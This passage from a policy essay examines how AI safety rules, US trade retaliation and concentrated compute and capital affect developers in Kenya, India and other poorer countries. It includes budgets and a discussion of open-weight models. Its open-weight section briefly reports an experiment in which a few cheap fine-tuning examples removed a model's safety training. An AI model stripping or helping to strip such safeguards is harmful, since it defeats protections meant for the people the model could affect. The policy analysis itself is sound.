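Recent American actions make the fear reasonable. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. The next day, President Trump said the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The investigation relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign policies it judges unfair to American commerce. A trade adviser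 quoted in the Chinese outlet Yicai noted that such tariffs often hit industries unrelated to the original dispute (Feng, *Trump threatens huge retaliatory tariffs on the EU*, 2026).

Poorer countries have more to lose. In November 2026 the United States proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies over excess industrial capacity. India's rate would be up to 25%, or 17% if it concludes a trade deal (Feng, 2026, *Trump administration wields the Section 301 tariff stick again*). The difference is $80 million in duties on every $1 billion of exports, forty times India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety. The proposal is unrelated to AI rules, but it gives India a strong reason to avoid giving the United States a new grievance while they negotiate.

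In 2025, while trying to avoid higher tariffs, India gave up a 6% levy on online advertising that fell mainly on American companies. Kenya and Nigeria have reason to pay attention, because St. Louis reports that the 2026 list of trade barriers includes their data-protection laws and taxes on digital services.

Still, Dias offers no case of a poorer country dropping an AI safety rule because of a threat, and the known examples concern taxes, competition law and platform fines. Kenya's AI bill stalled over objections at home. Nigeria fined Meta $220 million and a tribunal upheld the fine, so a large developing country can sometimes act against an American company. A modest testing requirement that applies equally to everyone is a less obvious target than a tax that falls almost entirely on American firms.

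Fear of retaliation could nevertheless produce the entrenchment that critics blame on safety rules. Suppose Kenya passes a testing law and then, to avoid a dispute with Washington, exempts foreign suppliers or never inspects them. Local developers would pay for testing while the foreign incumbents paid nothing. Kenya's clothing exporters might lobby for the exemption, since American tariffs could cost them far more than the law would save any borrower who lobbied against it.

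A government worried about this can reduce the risk without exempting anyone. It can notify the WTO of its draft rules, limit its own tests to what foreign tests don't cover, and share tests with its neighbours. If Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda adopted one Swahili test, a foreign company would pay for it once and would lose four markets if it left. The United States would also have to dispute the test with four governments instead of one.

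## Dependence on foreign models, computing and capital

If a foreign AI company left Kenya over a testing rule, few local developers could replace its model, because most lack the computing power and money to train one. That shortage also makes it harder to blame safety rules for the lack of local competitors, since local developers might not have entered the market even without the rules.

### Competing without safety rules

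Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Dias cites an estimate that the country has 75% of GPU clusters, which are groups of the chips that train and run models. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives the same figure for May 2025, but as a share of the clusters' combined performance rather than their number, and gives China 15%. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects from companies' disclosed plans that the American share of AI data-centre power capacity will rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% by 2030.

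Dias also reports that only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. That number comes from a University of Oxford census of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud providers. The census found suitable data centres in only one African country, South Africa, and one South American country, Brazil. But it left out smaller local providers, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* points out, so it somewhat understates the available computing.

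A developer in Nairobi can rent chips abroad instead of using a data centre in Kenya, unless a localisation rule requires its data to stay in the country. Paying for the chips is the harder problem. A Brookings essay on open-access AI in Africa cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African data-science platform. Only 1% had GPUs on site, and 4% paid for them through a cloud service. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools.

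Capital is even more concentrated. Only about $3.7 billion of the worldwide venture capital and private equity investment in AI reported in Angel One's *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026) went outside the United States, Europe and Asia, to regions including Africa and Latin America. The African figures below come from *South Africa Leads Egypt on AI Funding* (Tech In Africa and Whitehead, 2026).

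| Money raised for AI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2025 | $225.8 billion |
| United States, 2025 | $188.8 billion |
| India, 2025 | $1.34 billion |
| 159 African start-ups, all funding up to mid-2025 | $803 million |
| South African start-ups, 2026 to early November | $55 million |
| Egyptian start-ups, 2026 to early November | $22 million |

The African totals are probably too low, because databases often list AI companies as financial or health companies, according to TechCabal's *What does it mean to be an AI startup in Africa?* Even a complete count would show too little funding to train a frontier model. Brookings cites a projection that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, more than all 159 African AI start-ups had ever raised. African technology companies of every kind raised $4.1 billion in 2025, according to Partech (2026), enough for about four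 such runs.

*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* attributes nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models to the United States and China (Poleg), so Africa's share must be close to zero. In November 2026, the Nairobi venture firm Enza Capital launched an AI fund that will not back frontier models and had raised $21 million of its $60 million target by its first close (Whitehead (2026), in *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund*). Repealing every frontier safety law would therefore not give Kenya a frontier developer.

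Local firms do, however, already sell products built on existing models. Launch Base Africa (2026) counted at least 28 AI-focused African start-ups that raised money in 2025, including KERA Health, which raised $10 million. Such firms can operate where there are no safety rules, but some may be so close to breaking even that compliance costs would determine whether they survive.

### A budget for adapting an open-weight model

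Suppose the credit-scoring start-up in Nairobi adapts an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters by training it on another billion tokens. That takes

6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

At the chip speed and $2 hourly rent assumed earlier, the run would take 33 hours and cost $67, and twenty attempts would cost about $1,300. Serving customers costs much more, because renting one chip for a year costs $17,500, or about $1,460 a month. That monthly price is near the bottom of the $500 to $64,000 range that Dias gives for Google's cloud.

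The budget below also uses the earlier assumption that each of the ten staff costs €20,000 a year, and converts dollars at $1.15 to the euro. It leaves out premises and other overheads.

| First-year cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eight staff for engineering, sales and management | €160,000 |
| Two staff to collect and check data | €40,000 |
| Computing | €16,000 |
| **Total before compliance** | **€216,000** |
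| Compliance with basic duties like those in Kenya's bill | €13,000 |
| Or compliance with the EU's high-risk duties, including quality management | €55,000–73,000 |

Basic duties would take up 6% of the budget once their cost is added to it, and the EU's duties would take up 20% to 25%. Compliance would be the largest item only if it cost more than €160,000, twelve times the estimate for basic duties and more than twice the highest estimate for the EU's.

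However, a cost can decide whether a firm enters the market even if it isn't the firm's largest. At a 20% margin, the start-up needs €1.08 million in sales to break even without compliance costs. Basic duties add €65,000 to that figure, and the EU's duties add €275,000 to €365,000. A founder who expects €1.2 million in sales would therefore go ahead under the basic duties but not under the EU's.

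Pay and chip rents could easily rise by as much as compliance would cost. If the start-up had to pay two engineers the €62,400 each in the European study to stop them leaving, its costs would rise by almost €85,000, more than the highest compliance estimate. This is a real risk in countries that lose skilled people, such as India, which sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety*. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes a shortage that may price out researchers, so chip rents could rise too. If they doubled, the extra €16,000 would exceed the cost of the basic duties.

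A shortage of capital can also make compliance a heavier burden. *Africa Has More AI Founders and Fewer First Cheques* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that only 190 African companies of any kind raised $100,000 or more in the first half of 2026. For a firm that raised $100,000, basic duties would take about 15% of the money, compared with less than 3% of the Nairobi start-up's €500,000. Lack of capital can be the larger problem overall even when compliance costs are what finally put a poorly funded firm out of business.

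### How duties on suppliers affect their customers

A rule that applies only to a supplier can also affect the local developers that use its models. A company that offers a model through its own service can watch for misuse, fix a fault or cut off a user, but it can't do any of this to copies of the model once it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20 in total, undid a model's safety training. A company with a legal duty to reduce risks may therefore keep its weights private.

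The EU's heaviest duties are unlikely to have this effect on the models that small firms use. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵ systemic-risk threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The largest version needs about eight powerful chips to run. Renting them for a year would cost around €122,000, almost a quarter of the Nairobi start-up's seed round, so the start-up would lose little if Meta withheld that version. It could still lose indirectly, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

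Rules could also lead suppliers to turn away small customers. Suppose a law requires a supplier to verify each business customer, which costs $500, and the supplier keeps half of what a customer pays. A customer who spends $1,000 a month is worth $6,000 a year to the supplier, so it runs the check. One who spends $50 a month is worth only $300 a year, so the supplier refuses the account or charges for the check. The supplier might block a whole country for the same reason if it needed local legal advice and expected few sales there.

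### Releases and restrictions since 2025

Companies have continued to publish open-weight models since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. Three days after the duties began, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In February 2026 Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 family, which includes small versions that run on ordinary computers.

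These releases are good evidence that the duties did not end the supply of open-weight models, but weaker evidence that the duties had no effect. The European Commission could not fine model providers during the first year, and Chinese companies may worry less about European law than American companies do. Also, nobody can count the models that companies decided not to publish.

Companies have withheld products for different reasons, and legal risk is most plausible as the reason in Meta's case. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A Kenyan start-up could still use them, so the restriction, like Meta's in 2024, hurt European developers more than African ones.

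Commercial motives explain other cases better. OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models years before the EU's duties took effect, and Brookings notes that the French company Mistral also became less open in 2024. A company that sells access to a model loses revenue if customers can download it for free.

Developers gave security as the reason for their most restrictive releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners it named were large American organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. A bank in Nairobi might benefit when Microsoft repairs its software, but the bank could not use the model to find flaws in its own systems.

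The American government also tried to restrict access by country. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Brookings reports that the rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African. Gomes reports that the government withdrew it in May 2025. The rule was a national security export control, so it shows how security policy can exclude poorer countries, but it isn't evidence that testing requirements do.

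Reputation can also affect access to models. Sienka Dounia, an African AI safety researcher, told the Brookings author that requests for access had met with scepticism. The essay suggests that African researchers form organisations with common standards for testing models, which could make developers more willing to give them access. Developers would also need to vet only the organisation instead of every researcher in it.

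### Documentation that saves local firms work

Duties on suppliers can also help their customers. Without the documentation that the EU requires, each company building on a general-purpose model has to find out for itself what the model can do and where it fails.

If chip time costs $2 an hour, running the Stanford team's HELM tests on 30 models would cost about $77,000, or about $2,600 per model. If 100 start-ups built on the same model and each repeated the tests, they would spend about $260,000 in total on results the supplier could have published once.

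The start-up in Nairobi would still have to test its own product. A supplier's test results don't cover Kenyan borrowers, and further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. The start-up can use the supplier's documentation to see which tests to repeat and which languages the supplier didn't test.

The EU's exemption for open models reduces this benefit, because a developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence need not give its customers this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. The exemption makes publishing cheaper but leaves the firms that rely most on free models with less information. Some developers provide guidance voluntarily, as Alibaba did by publishing instructions for deploying Qwen3.5. Requiring a short summary of known failures and tested languages would cost a developer little and help every firm that adapts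 its model.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could make poorer countries less safe. Most countries cannot train advanced models, so downloading one is among their best ways to adapt AI to local needs. Without that option, he expects users to turn to foreign cloud services, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less of how people use AI. Restriction would then increase dependence without reducing the danger much.

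His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. But neither example concerns developers in poor countries or shows that evasion made anyone less safe than open access would have.

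The case against unrestricted weights is that poorer countries have fewer resources to prevent harm or help its victims, as Dias points out. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) studied 35 official speeches and statements, along with AI strategies from across Africa, and found that governments paid comparatively little attention to safety. It also describes how altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. A propagandist could produce such material with an open-weight model, and no company could cut off their access.

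That election took place three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so restricting today's open-weight models would not have prevented the harm. A Kenyan ban also would not stop someone abroad from using a model against Kenyans. Closed models are not completely safe, since the experiment Gomes cites also worked on an OpenAI model. But OpenAI can withdraw access to a model it hosts, which nobody can do once a model's weights are published.

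The best policy depends on what a model can do. Removing the safeguards from a small model that identifies crop diseases creates little danger, but restricting it could put a local developer out of business. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would endanger every country, including those with the weakest laboratories and hospitals, and few local developers could afford to run it. Testing the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights would protect poorer countries with little effect on their developers. Smaller models would also need testing as they become more capable.

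Gomes would rather put safeguards in the chips. Tamper-resistant hardware could keep a signed record of every large training run, so people could still download weights while regulators checked how they used the most powerful computers. Existing chips mostly lack this hardware, and the design depends on cooperation from a few companies such as Nvidia. It could also create a new form of dependence, because in one version a chip would slow down or stop when its operating licence expired. A foreign authority could then shut down a data centre in Nairobi by refusing to renew the licence. Gomes proposes that regional bodies, for example under the African Union, verify compliance instead, which would give Kenya some say over the use of that power.
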